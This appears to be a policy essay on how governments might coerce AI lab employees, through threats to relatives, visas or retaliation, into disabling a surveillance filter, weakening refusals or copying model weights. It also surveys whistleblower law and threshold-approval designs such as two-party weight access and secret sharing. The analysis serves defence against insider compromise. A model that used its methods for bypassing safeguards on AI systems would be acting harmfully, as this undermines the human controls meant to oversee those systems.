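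The best-documented cases involve journalists at news organizations whose coverage a foreign government wants to change. Radio Free Asia, which the American government funds, has reported on the mass detention of Uyghurs in China. In 2014, Chinese authorities detained three brothers of Shohret Hoshur, one of the station's reporters. In early 2018, they detained about two dozen relatives of his colleague Gulchehra Hoja. Both reporters kept working. In 2017, Iran froze the assets of more than 150 current and former staff and contributors of the BBC's Persian service. Iranian officials have also questioned their parents and siblings.

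Governments have also used relatives to put pressure on people in the United States. In 2017 agents working for China flew the elderly father of Xu Jin, a former Chinese official, to New Jersey to persuade Xu to go home and face charges. Someone later left a note on Xu's door suggesting that his wife and children would be all right if he went back. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over the campaign.

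A hostile government can also reach staff when they travel. Russia put Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, on a wanted list in 2023. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warned that someone in his position could end up in Russian custody by visiting certain countries, and pointed to an activist who vanished in Kyrgyzstan and reappeared in a Moscow detention center.

There is no publicly known case of a government threatening an AI lab employee's relatives to gain access to a model or change a policy. But a lab's model weights are worth much more to a foreign government than one reporter's silence, and threatening relatives is no harder when the target works at a lab.

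### Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter

The closest case inside a technology company involved bribes. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's partnerships with media figures in the Middle East. In late 2014 he met an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now Saudi Arabia's crown prince, who gave him a luxury watch. Abouammo looked up private details of accounts critical of the Saudi government and received at least $300,000, some of it through a relative's bank account in Lebanon.

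Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, was an engineer who helped keep Twitter's site running. His job did not require users' personal data, but he had access to it. In 2015, after a meeting with the same aide, he looked up information on more than 6,000 accounts over about six months. Twitter's managers confronted him that December and put him on leave, and he flew to Saudi Arabia with his family the next day. Prosecutors charged both men in 2019, but Alzabarah is still not in US custody. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

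The prosecutors' case involved money and favors, not threats to relatives. In the silver-or-lead model, this was nearly all silver. But the Saudi government could also have used lead, since an engineer with family in Riyadh would have had to consider what might happen to them if the engineer refused the aide.

Data leaked from Twitter may also have exposed Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker in Riyadh who ran an anonymous account that made fun of the government. Police arrested him in 2018, and a court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. His sister, who lives in California, believes the leak exposed him. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check how the police identified him.

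### Restricting staff with relatives abroad

Suppose one of the three Larkfield employees who can copy the weights has parents in Tehran. She is loyal to the company and believes in the red line. A stranger calls her from her father's phone and says the police are questioning him. Larkfield can't help him, and it can't get the weights back if she copies them.

Someone could want to keep her away from the weights without doubting her character, because threats against her parents could be used to pressure her. The guidelines for US security clearances already treat close relatives in some countries as a risk for this reason. A restriction might also protect her parents, because an official in Tehran gains little by threatening the family of someone who has no access. Alexander Yen, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, wants Western countries to treat "flight risk"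 as real when they decide who gets training, computing power and frontier models. He suggests cooling-off periods and reporting after employment ends for researchers whose training was paid for by the public, but he opposes restrictions by ethnicity or nationality.

That distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Most people were born in the country where their parents live, so a rule about relatives would mostly affect immigrants from a few countries. US law forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, except in jobs that have national security requirements under a statute or executive order, and most lab jobs have none. The rule would also do labs a lot of harm, because so many leading AI researchers trained in China. Yen himself mentions Song-Chun Zhu, who left a Los Angeles university for Beijing in 2020 because of generous funding there and suspicion in the United States.

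The rule would also miss many of the people it is meant to stop. It might have caught Alzabarah but probably not Abouammo, and Linwei Ding seems to have copied Google's files for profit, without any threat to his family. Katherine Herbig, who studied decades of American spies for the Defense Department, found that money and divided loyalties motivated them far more often than coercion did. But she could study only the cases that investigators uncovered, and someone who spies to protect a parent has good reason to hide the motive.

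Much of the disagreement goes away once the question is about particular jobs. If Larkfield had 60 employees with close family in countries that pressure emigrants, a company-wide rule would hold back all 60 to protect the few jobs with access to the weights. For those few jobs, the case for asking about relatives is strong. The lab could ask every candidate the same questions, wherever they were born, and consider the answers alongside other facts, such as whether the relatives live openly under their own names or whether an official has contacted them before. It could also change the job so that nobody can copy the weights alone.

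Supporters of a broad ban also tend to overlook that it discourages employees from reporting coercion. The lab's best chance of stopping a coerced employee is for her to report the call before she does anything. She will be much less likely to do so if she knows that having a father in Tehran is enough to lose her the job, and she may never have told the lab about him.

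## What whistleblower and retaliation law covers

An employee who reports a threat, or reports that her lab has given in to one, could face punishment from the lab, the government or both. Whistleblower statutes mostly restrain employers, so they may stop a lab from firing her, but they don't stop an official from revoking her visa. Her protection against officials comes mainly from the Constitution, which gives her fairly strong rights but few ways to enforce them.

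### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI apologized, dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

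A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but no law yet covered many of the dangers that worried them. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators.

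*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) gives AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the federal bill. California already has staff protections in SB 53, its 2025 law requiring labs to publish safety frameworks.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting certain dangers, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a covered employee as one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a theft of model weights that causes injury. Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone above them at the lab, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate.

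It is unclear how many employees this includes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that most people whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide. At Larkfield, the head of safety is surely covered, and the three people with access to the weights probably are. The directors, trustees and outside evaluator among its 34 key persons are not employees, so SB 53 does not protect them.

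A covered employee can report a danger that breaks no law only if it is a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity.

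Neither red line in the Anthropic dispute fits this definition well. Mass surveillance can do great harm without killing anyone, and an autonomous weapon that killed 51 people in a lawful military operation would fall under the exclusion for federal activity.

Every other employee in California has some protection under an older section of the state's Labor Code, which covers reports to a manager or a government agency about a suspected violation of any law. SB 53 makes that section more useful by turning some of a large lab's promises into legal duties, so any employee can report the lab for breaking its own published safety framework or making a materially false statement about following it. But neither law explicitly protects someone who goes to a journalist, even when the danger is imminent.

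Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that an employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can also order the lab to stop retaliating before the case is over if there is reasonable cause to believe it broke the law, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which the Institute for Law & AI thinks is far too little to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

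A large lab must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, tell the employee each month what it has done about her report, and share reports each quarter with its officers and directors, except any she accuses. Larkfield's directors could then learn that the lab had broken a red line, even if the chief executive had kept it from them. However, nothing explicitly forbids a lab from working out who sent an anonymous report, which may be easy on a small team.

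### Other states and the European Union

Illinois copied most of California's rules into SB 315, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its section on AI staff lacks California's provisions on burden of proof and fast injunctions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois staff protections as stronger than California's because they require an anonymous channel and regular updates, but California's act requires those too.

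The main advantage in Illinois is the state's general Whistleblower Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) extends that act to reports of violations of the new AI law. The general act also protects any employee who tells a government agency in good faith about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Employees can sue under the general act, though SB 315 itself creates no right to sue.

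New York's RAISE Act also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but it has no staff protections. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that an amendment removed them from the bill. The office of the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, believed that state labor law already covered most or all of the same conduct. That may well be right, because New York's general law protects contractors and former employees as well as current ones, and covers dangers to the public even when no law is broken. A contractor who tests models in New York may therefore have better protection than one in San Francisco.

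Connecticut's rules have been in force since October 1, 2026, but they are weak. *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) limits the penalty to $1,000 per violation. It forbids labs to have a rule, policy or contract that allows retaliation, so a manager who simply fires someone might not violate it. The employee may still have a claim under the state's general whistleblower law.

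The European Union goes further than any of these states. Since August 2, 2026, its Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of violations of the AI Act. It covers contractors, board members, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. Whistleblowers can report inside the company or to an outside authority. They can also go public if the authority fails to act in time, or if they have good reason to think the public is in imminent danger. An employer that dismisses a whistleblower must prove that it had another reason.

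The directive works through each member state's law, so it mainly helps people who work in Europe. It also has a gap similar to that in the American laws, because the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The directive could protect an engineer in Paris who reported that her lab had helped a European police force use a banned form of facial recognition, but probably not one who reported that her lab had helped a spy agency do the same.

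### The federal bill and the law for contractors

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give staff one national standard. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report in good faith, even if they cannot prove that anyone broke the law. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and a worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay (Legisletter's *S. 1792*). She would first complain to the Labor Department and could sue if it did not act. A lab could not make her sign these rights away (Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

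The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has sponsors from both parties, and 22 groups signed a letter supporting it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Senators introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, and sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, but it has stalled there. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed it in that committee in July 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

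Some lab staff already have federal protection because their employer sells to the government. Two statutes, one for the Defense Department and NASA and one for most civilian agencies, protect contractors' employees who report illegal conduct or an abuse of authority connected with a contract. They can report to a member of Congress or to an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency. Neither statute covers work for intelligence agencies, where surveillance complaints are especially likely.

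| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Outside recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Covered employees; all employees for legal violations | Catastrophic risks and legal violations | State and federal authorities |
| Illinois, from 2027 | The same groups | The same, plus other serious public dangers under the general act | State and federal authorities |
| New York, general law | Employees, former employees, contractors | Legal violations and serious public dangers | Public bodies, including legislatures |
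| European Union | Almost anyone with a working relationship | Violations of the AI Act | Authorities, and sometimes the public |
| Federal contractor statutes | Employees of contractors | Illegality or abuse connected with a contract | Congress, inspectors general and others |
| Federal AI bill, not passed | Employees, former employees, contractors | AI security flaws, violations and serious dangers | Congress and the Justice Department |

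### When an official presses the lab to punish someone

An official who wants to punish an employee might ask her employer to do it. The Supreme Court considered a similar tactic in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, allegedly told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the NRA's right to free speech. An official may criticize a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not threaten a third party in order to punish the group's speech.

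Suppose an official tells Larkfield's chief executive that its contracts will be safer once an outspoken engineer is gone. The engineer is in the NRA's position, and Larkfield is in Lloyd's. Her case is strong if she has evidence of the conversation and had spoken publicly about surveillance. It is weaker if she only refused to change a filter, because a judge might not regard that as speech.

She would also have to show that the official caused her dismissal. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, another 2024 case, people said federal officials had pressed social media companies to suppress their posts. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing because they had not tied specific harm to specific officials, partly because the companies had their own reasons for moderating posts. Larkfield could similarly have its own reasons for dismissing an engineer who annoys customers.

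Despite its victory, the NRA may get no money from Vullo. In July 2025 an appeals court granted her qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless the law was already clear when they acted.

### Retaliatory arrest and prosecution

In *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a person who sues officials for prompting a retaliatory prosecution must prove that there was no probable cause for the charges. William Moore's company made machines that read addresses on envelopes, and in the 1980s he lobbied Congress against a Postal Service plan that favored a rival technology. Postal inspectors investigated him and prosecutors charged him, but the judge acquitted him before the defense had to present its case. Moore then sued the inspectors for retaliation. The Court reasoned that prosecutors, who are immune from such suits, make the decision to charge, so a plaintiff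 needs strong evidence that an inspector's grudge led to the charges.

*Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019) extended this rule to arrests. Russell Bartlett said Alaska state troopers had arrested him at a winter sports festival because he refused to talk to one of them. The Court ruled against him because the officers had probable cause. It made an exception for people with objective evidence that police don't usually arrest others who do the same thing but haven't spoken out. For example, a critic of the police might sue over an arrest for jaywalking at a corner where jaywalking is common and rarely leads to arrest. In 2024 the Court said this evidence doesn't have to include an almost identical case in which police made no arrest.

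These rules best protect people who have done nothing that could look like a crime. Prosecutors can most easily find probable cause for the offenses over which they have wide discretion, such as false statements. An engineer who panicked and lied to an agent at her front door would probably lose a claim under *Hartman*, even with a memo showing that the agent came because her employer had refused a contract.

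### Damages from federal officers

Congress has long let people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights, but it has passed no matching law for federal officers. The Supreme Court allowed such a suit anyway in *Bivens* (1971), but has since refused almost every request to extend that ruling.

*Egbert v. Boule* (2022) ruled out these suits for retaliation. Robert Boule, who ran an inn near the Canadian border, said that a Border Patrol agent threw him to the ground and, after he complained, prompted a tax audit and other inquiries into his business. The justices split over whether he could sue for the violence, but all nine agreed that he could not seek damages for the retaliation. The majority thought Congress should decide whether to make officers pay damages, since the fear of lawsuits might make them too cautious.

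An employee still has two options. She can ask a judge to order officials to stop, as the law firms and Mark Zaid did successfully in the trial courts. She can also sometimes sue the government itself under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which covers wrongs by federal employees. Xiaoxing Xi, the physicist whom prosecutors wrongly accused over a "pocket heater", sued both the lead FBI agent and the government for damages. In 2023, eight years after his arrest, an appeals court rejected his constitutional claims against the agent but let parts of his case against the government proceed.

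### Classified information

An employee who sees wrongdoing in classified work can report it only to people authorized to hear it. If she works for an intelligence contractor, she would normally take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee can approach the committees herself, but she must follow the agency's directions for doing so securely.

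The complaint that led to President Trump's first impeachment used this route. In August 2019 the inspector general found it urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence did not send it to Congress within the required seven days. Congress received it in September after a public dispute. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. The law forbids reprisals against employees of intelligence contractors, but leaves it to the president to arrange enforcement.

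An employee who goes to a reporter instead risks prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917. The act makes it a crime to willfully give national defense information to someone who isn't entitled to it. If she passes the information on from memory, prosecutors must also show that she had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. Neither a good motive nor a benefit to the public is a defense. When Daniel Ellsberg was on trial for leaking a secret history of the Vietnam War, the judge would not let him tell the jury why he had copied it.

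The government has a serious argument for this strictness. Someone who sees one part of an operation may badly misjudge the harm of revealing it, and a trial over whether a leak served the public could expose more secrets. But the strictness also means a jury can't distinguish an employee who exposed an illegal program from one who leaked out of spite. Canada allows a limited public-interest defense, generally only if the person tried official channels first.

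### One engineer from start to finish

The Larkfield engineer on an H-1B visa maintains the surveillance filter. In this example, Larkfield is in San Francisco, has enough revenue for all of SB 53 to apply, and keeps its surveillance red line in its usage policy. An agency within the Department of Homeland Security uses a Larkfield model under an unclassified contract. An official there asks for the filter to be turned off for the agency's account, and the engineer's manager tells her to do it.

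The engineer can safely refuse to switch off the filter only if switching it off would be illegal. California law protects an employee who refuses to take part in an illegal act, but Larkfield's red line is a promise rather than a law, and she doesn't know whether the agency's plans are illegal. If they are lawful, Larkfield can probably fire her for refusing. She refuses anyway, and another engineer switches the filter off.

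To report it safely, she again needs to suspect a violation of law. SB 53's rules on catastrophic risk don't help, since nobody is likely to die. Her best argument may be that Larkfield still says on its website that it never supplies models for mass surveillance, which could be a deceptive business practice. If she also thinks the official is abusing his authority over the contract, the federal contractor statute for civilian agencies may protect her. Larkfield could have made this easier by putting the red line in its published safety framework, although a court might decide that a promise about surveillance doesn't belong in a framework for catastrophic risks.

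She then has to choose whom to tell. Larkfield's head of safety and the state attorney general are both reasonable choices. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that the attorney general's hotline must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review. The contractor statute covers reports to a member of Congress, but SB 53 may not, because it doesn't define "federal authority". If she takes documents, a 2016 federal law protects her from trade-secret charges as long as she gives them in confidence to a lawyer or an American official to report a suspected violation. None of these laws protects her if she posts the documents online.

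SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a lab and a federal agency. If the agency had written a strict secrecy clause into the contract, Larkfield could argue that the clause overrode her rights under the act. No court appears to have tested this argument. The older section of the Labor Code has no such exception.

Three weeks after she calls the hotline, Larkfield fires her, citing poor performance. She has a good claim against the company because the timing is suspicious and Larkfield must prove it would have fired her anyway. A judge may order Larkfield to take her back while the case continues.

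But her dismissal also starts the visa grace period of up to 60 days, and no whistleblower law pauses it. A lawsuit gives her no right to stay. If the judge rules on day 70, Larkfield may have to file a new petition for her, and she may have to wait abroad for a visa.

Immigration law has a narrow exception that can let H-1B workers stay and look for other work if they report violations of the visa program itself, such as underpayment. It doesn't cover a report about surveillance. The 2016 rule that created the grace period also allowed some workers in the green card queue to apply for a temporary work permit if their employer had retaliated against them. She might qualify, but the decision is up to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the agency she reported.

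If an official had asked Larkfield to fire her and she could prove it, she could sue him under *Vullo* for an order to stop. If he had her visa revoked instead, SB 53 would not help her because it binds only developers. Courts would rarely review the revocation, and under *Egbert* she could not recover damages from him.

An American colleague who made the same report would have the same claim against Larkfield, and winning it could take two years. If the agency had classified its request, only the colleague could have seen it, since the engineer can't normally hold a clearance. The colleague would then have to report his concerns through official channels, and could go to prison for telling the engineer what he had learned.

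### Whether such laws are still worth having

A whistleblower law can be useful even if it protects each employee poorly, because an official who wants a secret kept needs everyone who knows it to stay silent. Suppose each of the ten people on Larkfield's fine-tuning team has a 5 percent chance of reporting a secret order to weaken the model's refusals, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. If a new law raises each person's chance of reporting to 15 percent, the chance that nobody reports it falls to about 20 percent.

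The same law would help much less with the surveillance filter, where only two analysts read the logs. The chance that both stay silent would fall from about 90 percent to 72 percent. These figures are invented, and the effect would be weaker in both cases if employees shared the same risk, since ten people who fear the same visa office don't decide independently. Still, a chief executive pressed to drop a red line quietly could truthfully reply that someone would probably disclose it.

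An employee may have to report the pressure to the government that is applying it, and the report may only identify her as the person resisting. SB 53 names federal authorities as recipients of reports, and the federal bill names the Justice Department, which answers to the president. Inspectors general are supposed to be independent, but Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

This objection applies only when the pressure comes from the US government. If police in Tehran threaten an engineer's father, the FBI is a sensible place to report it.

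Reporting to a state official reduces the problem when the pressure is federal. California's voters elect their attorney general, and the president can't fire him or her. But the attorney general may pass an employee's report on to the federal government after considering the risks to national security and trade secrets. A state also has little power to stop a federal agency from pressuring employees, although it can act against the lab. Trump has threatened the state laws too. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes that an executive order he issued in December 2025 set out possible lawsuits against states over "the most onerous and excessive" AI laws. State officials can also apply improper pressure, as Vullo allegedly did.

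Foreign regulators are harder for Washington to influence, but reporting to them is riskier for an engineer in California. The 2016 trade-secret protection covers reports to American officials, not to the European Commission, and sending technical details abroad could lead to an export-control charge. A European regulator is a much better choice for staff who work in Europe.

A legislature may be the best place to report pressure from a president, because members of the opposing party can hear the complaint and hold hearings on it. Members of Congress can't fire anyone at an agency, but they can make a secret request public, and the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in debate. California could help by stating that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

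Choosing the right recipient for a report does not help an engineer who has to leave the country 60 days after she is dismissed. An H-1B worker currently has more protection when she reports that her employer underpays her than when she reports that it has secretly crossed a red line. Congress could extend the exception for workers who report visa violations to those who report dangers from AI, and let them stay in the country until a court has decided their case.

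## Sharing decisions so that no one person is enough

Whistleblower laws take effect after someone has crossed a red line. A lab can act earlier by arranging its work so that no single employee can cross it. An official then gains little by threatening an engineer on an H-1B visa, because she can truthfully say she can't do what he wants.

### How many must agree and how many can block

A threshold rule requires at least *k* of *n* people to agree before an action can go ahead. At Larkfield, any one of five filter engineers can switch off the surveillance filter, so the threshold is one of five. Larkfield could instead make the system accept the change only after three of the five have approved it.

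The threshold also determines how many people must refuse to block the act. If *k* of *n* people must approve, it takes *n − k + 1* refusals. All five engineers have to refuse to save the filter if one approval is enough to remove it, but one refusal is enough if all five must approve.

Suppose an official presses all five engineers, each gives in with probability *p* = 0.3, and none of them is influenced by the others. The probability that at least *k* of *n* people give in is

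*P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ*, summed over *i* from *k* to *n*.

*C(n, i)* is the number of ways to choose *i* people out of *n*. With a threshold of three, the chance that exactly three give in is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7², or 0.132. Adding the chances for exactly four (0.028) and all five (0.002) gives about 0.16. If one approval is enough, the chance that the filter is switched off is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. If all five must approve, it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.002.

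A lab should require many approvals to loosen a safeguard but few for acts that protect people, such as tightening a safeguard, stopping a model or reporting a problem. If Larkfield could publish its risk report only if all five authors signed it, an official who wanted to suppress it would need just one of them to refuse, and his chance of success would be 0.83.

Larkfield can also undo the protection by accident. Suppose it appoints four deputies, so that somebody is always available, but still asks for only three approvals. If the official can press all nine, the chance that at least three give in is about 0.54, more than three times as high as before. Requiring five approvals would lower it to about 0.10.

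### When one measure reaches everyone

These figures assume that the engineers give in or hold out independently. If they all have the same kind of visa, one rule can put pressure on all of them at once. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance of a measure that makes all five give in. To keep each engineer's overall chance of giving in at 0.3, the chance without such a measure must be 0.125, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3.

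| Approvals needed out of five | Separate exposure | Shared exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.20 |

With shared exposure, requiring all five approvals is hardly safer than requiring three, because the measure that sways three engineers also sways the other two. Adding people with the same visa doesn't help much either. If nine people shared the exposure and five had to approve, the probability would still be 0.20. If three people with separate exposures all had to agree, it would fall to 0.027. Differences in what approvers have to lose therefore matter more than the number of approvers.

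If four of Larkfield's five filter engineers are on H-1B visas, one visa measure can put pressure on enough of them to get the three approvals needed to switch off the filter. Larkfield could transfer two of those four engineers' approval rights, one to a lawyer who is a US citizen and the other to a manager in its London office. The visa measure would then affect only two approvers. British officials could now press the London manager, but that one approval wouldn't be enough to switch off the filter.

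Any group of approvers will share some exposure to pressure. All five would still work for the same chief executive, and a prosecutor could investigate any of them. US law also limits a lab's freedom to choose approvers by citizenship, so it is safer to spread the approvals across departments, offices and people who don't depend on the lab for their income.

### How to buy a committee for three cents

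An engineer may give in more easily when her approval is only one of three, because she can tell herself that the others will decide the matter anyway. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004; published 2007) showed how an outsider can exploit this.

In his example, three neighbors own a green area, and a developer wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses. The sale needs two votes out of three, and each neighbor would lose $10,000 if it went through. The developer offers each of them one cent for a yes vote, plus $10,000 if that vote is decisive.

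Each neighbor considers what the other two might do. If they vote the same way, his vote can't change the outcome, and he gains a cent by voting yes. If they split, his yes vote costs him $10,000, but the developer pays him $10,000.01, so he still gains a cent. All three therefore vote yes, nobody's vote is decisive, and the developer gets land that they valued at $30,000 for three cents in bribes.

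The trick works on a committee of any size and under any voting rule except unanimity. If the vote must be unanimous, every yes vote is decisive, so the developer would have to pay all three neighbors in full. Talking beforehand doesn't help the neighbors unless they can make binding agreements.

Dal Bó's developer can only pay people, but an official could use threats in the same way. He could hint that anyone who refuses to approve a change will face a slow visa renewal, and that the person whose refusal blocks it will lose her visa. An employee who would rather see the red line broken than lose her visa is then better off approving, no matter what her colleagues do. If they all reason this way, they all approve and he doesn't have to punish anyone.

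*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* describes a similar tactic by Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader. Testimony against Hoffa suggests that he tried to convince jurors he had already bought the rest of the jury. A juror who believes this thinks his own vote hardly matters and will sell it for less. An official could tell a lab's approvers the same lie, so the approvers need a safe way to ask each other whether an official has contacted them.

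The developer's plan also depends on the neighbors caring only about the result. Suppose each neighbor would also feel bad about voting yes, and would pay $1,000 to avoid it even if the sale went through anyway. The cheapest way to buy the committee would then cost about $3,000. If voting yes troubled each of them as much as losing $30,000, the cheapest way would cost about $80,000. This is a reason to choose approvers who feel personally responsible for what they sign.

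### What secret votes gain and lose

The three-cent bribe works only if the developer can see how each neighbor voted. If the votes are secret, she knows only whether the sale went through, so she can promise payment only for that result. She must then offer two of the neighbors a little over $10,000 each, which raises the cost to about $20,000.

But secrecy also hides the votes from people who ought to see them. If a lab's committee secretly votes to drop a red line, the directors can't tell which members gave in. Dal Bó points out that voters who can't see how members voted have to replace all of them or none, whereas public votes let them keep the honest members and remove the others. In his model, secrecy works better when members care a lot about the result and little about being seen to vote for it. He thinks public votes can work better when the people watching are well informed and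 can hold members to account. A lab's red line may well be a case for secrecy, because the public usually can't see how members vote, while an official might be able to.

Secret votes also create practical problems for a lab. If all five must agree, a successful vote reveals how everyone voted. The system that controls the filter also needs a log of approvals, or nobody could investigate a misuse. One compromise is to keep the names in a sealed record that an outside auditor can open after a year, or earlier if the board suspects coercion.

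An official who can't see the votes can still threaten the whole group. If he tells all five engineers that they will lose their visas unless they turn the filter off, he doesn't need to know who refused. But he would have to punish all five if it stayed on, and any of them might tell a reporter.

### Two officers and two keys

Militaries have used shared decisions for decades to keep one person from misusing a nuclear weapon. Under the US military's two-person rule, two authorized people must be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

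In an underground launch center for Minuteman missiles, two officers separately check that a launch order is authentic. They then have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. This counts as only one vote, and a launch normally needs a second from a crew in another center. Any crew that sees an unauthorized vote can send a command to cancel it.

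The two-person rule for nuclear weapons protects well against an officer who is disturbed, bribed or blackmailed, but not against an improper order from the president, who alone can order their use and whose orders the officers are there to carry out. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

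A lab that requires two engineers to approve a change can still be pressured through one person if both engineers have the same boss. The rule would stop an official who had frightened only one of them. It would be much less useful if he had frightened the chief executive, who could order both engineers to approve the change and replace them if they refused.

### The key-holders of the internet's root zone

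The internet's root zone handles that problem better because most of its key-holders work for someone else. The root zone is the top level of the domain name system, which translates names into the numerical addresses computers use. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has forged the answers they get. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the California nonprofit ICANN, looks after the one master key on which all these signatures ultimately depend.

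PTI keeps the key inside tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. Each site has seven outside experts, called cryptographic officers, who each hold the physical key to a safe deposit box. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, the boxes contain smart cards that activate the devices, and officers attend a signing ceremony once or twice a year. At least three of a site's seven must take part. PTI publishes the script and streams the ceremony online, so outsiders can check each step.

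Another seven people hold smart cards that can decrypt a backup of the master key after a catastrophe. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires five of the seven cards for this recovery. The cards are useless without the encrypted backup, so even all seven holders together couldn't recover the key with their cards alone.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 21 people as coming from 17 countries. The seven officers for each site come from seven countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka for the eastern site and Tanzania, Iceland and Brazil for the western one. The recovery group has two Americans and one person each from China, the Czech Republic, Denmark, New Zealand and Trinidad and Tobago, so any five of its members would come from at least four countries. Nobody directly affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign, the American company that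 publishes the root zone, can hold one of these roles.

No single government could easily press enough key-holders to misuse the key. Most key-holders also have little to lose by refusing, since the role isn't their job. But the United States could do more than the officers' nationalities suggest, because both sites are on American soil. A court could order PTI to hand over the devices, and foreign officers need permission to enter the country. Officials could delay a ceremony by keeping enough officers out, but they couldn't make them sign anything.

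A five-of-seven rule also lets any three holders prevent recovery. PTI accepts this risk because it has several working copies of the key and expects never to need the backup. In February 2020 it postponed an ordinary ceremony for several days because a safe wouldn't open. That April the pandemic kept officers at home, so some sent their safe deposit keys to the site and watched remotely. PTI also signed several months of material in advance so that it could hold fewer ceremonies. These measures kept the system working, but with less independent control than its designers intended.

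### Access to model weights

A lab can apply the same principle to its model weights. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced two-party authorization for access to its model weights, along with limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. With two-party authorization, none of the three people at Larkfield who can copy the weights could do so alone.

An engineer who needed the weights would first state which files she wanted, why and for how long. Someone from another team would then check the request. If that person approved it, the system would give her temporary access inside the secure cluster and record what she did. If both people were under pressure, the limit on copying speed would give the lab's security team more time to notice and respond. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file takes more than 11 days to copy.

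A stronger version keeps the weights encrypted and splits the key among several people by a method called secret sharing. To let any three of five people recover the key, the lab's software picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value, then gives each person a different point elsewhere on it. Any three points determine the parabola, and therefore the key. Two people who combine their points learn nothing about the key, because every possible key has a parabola that passes through both points.

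But the pieces of the key have to be put together on some computer, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy the key. An administrator who can edit the list of approvers could add a friend to it, and many companies keep an emergency account that bypasses normal approvals. All these people belong on the list of key persons, and the threshold rule must cover their actions too. A lab that trains and serves a model all day can't keep the model's weights locked up, so it has to rely partly on limiting what each program may do with them.

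### Anthropic's trustees and founders

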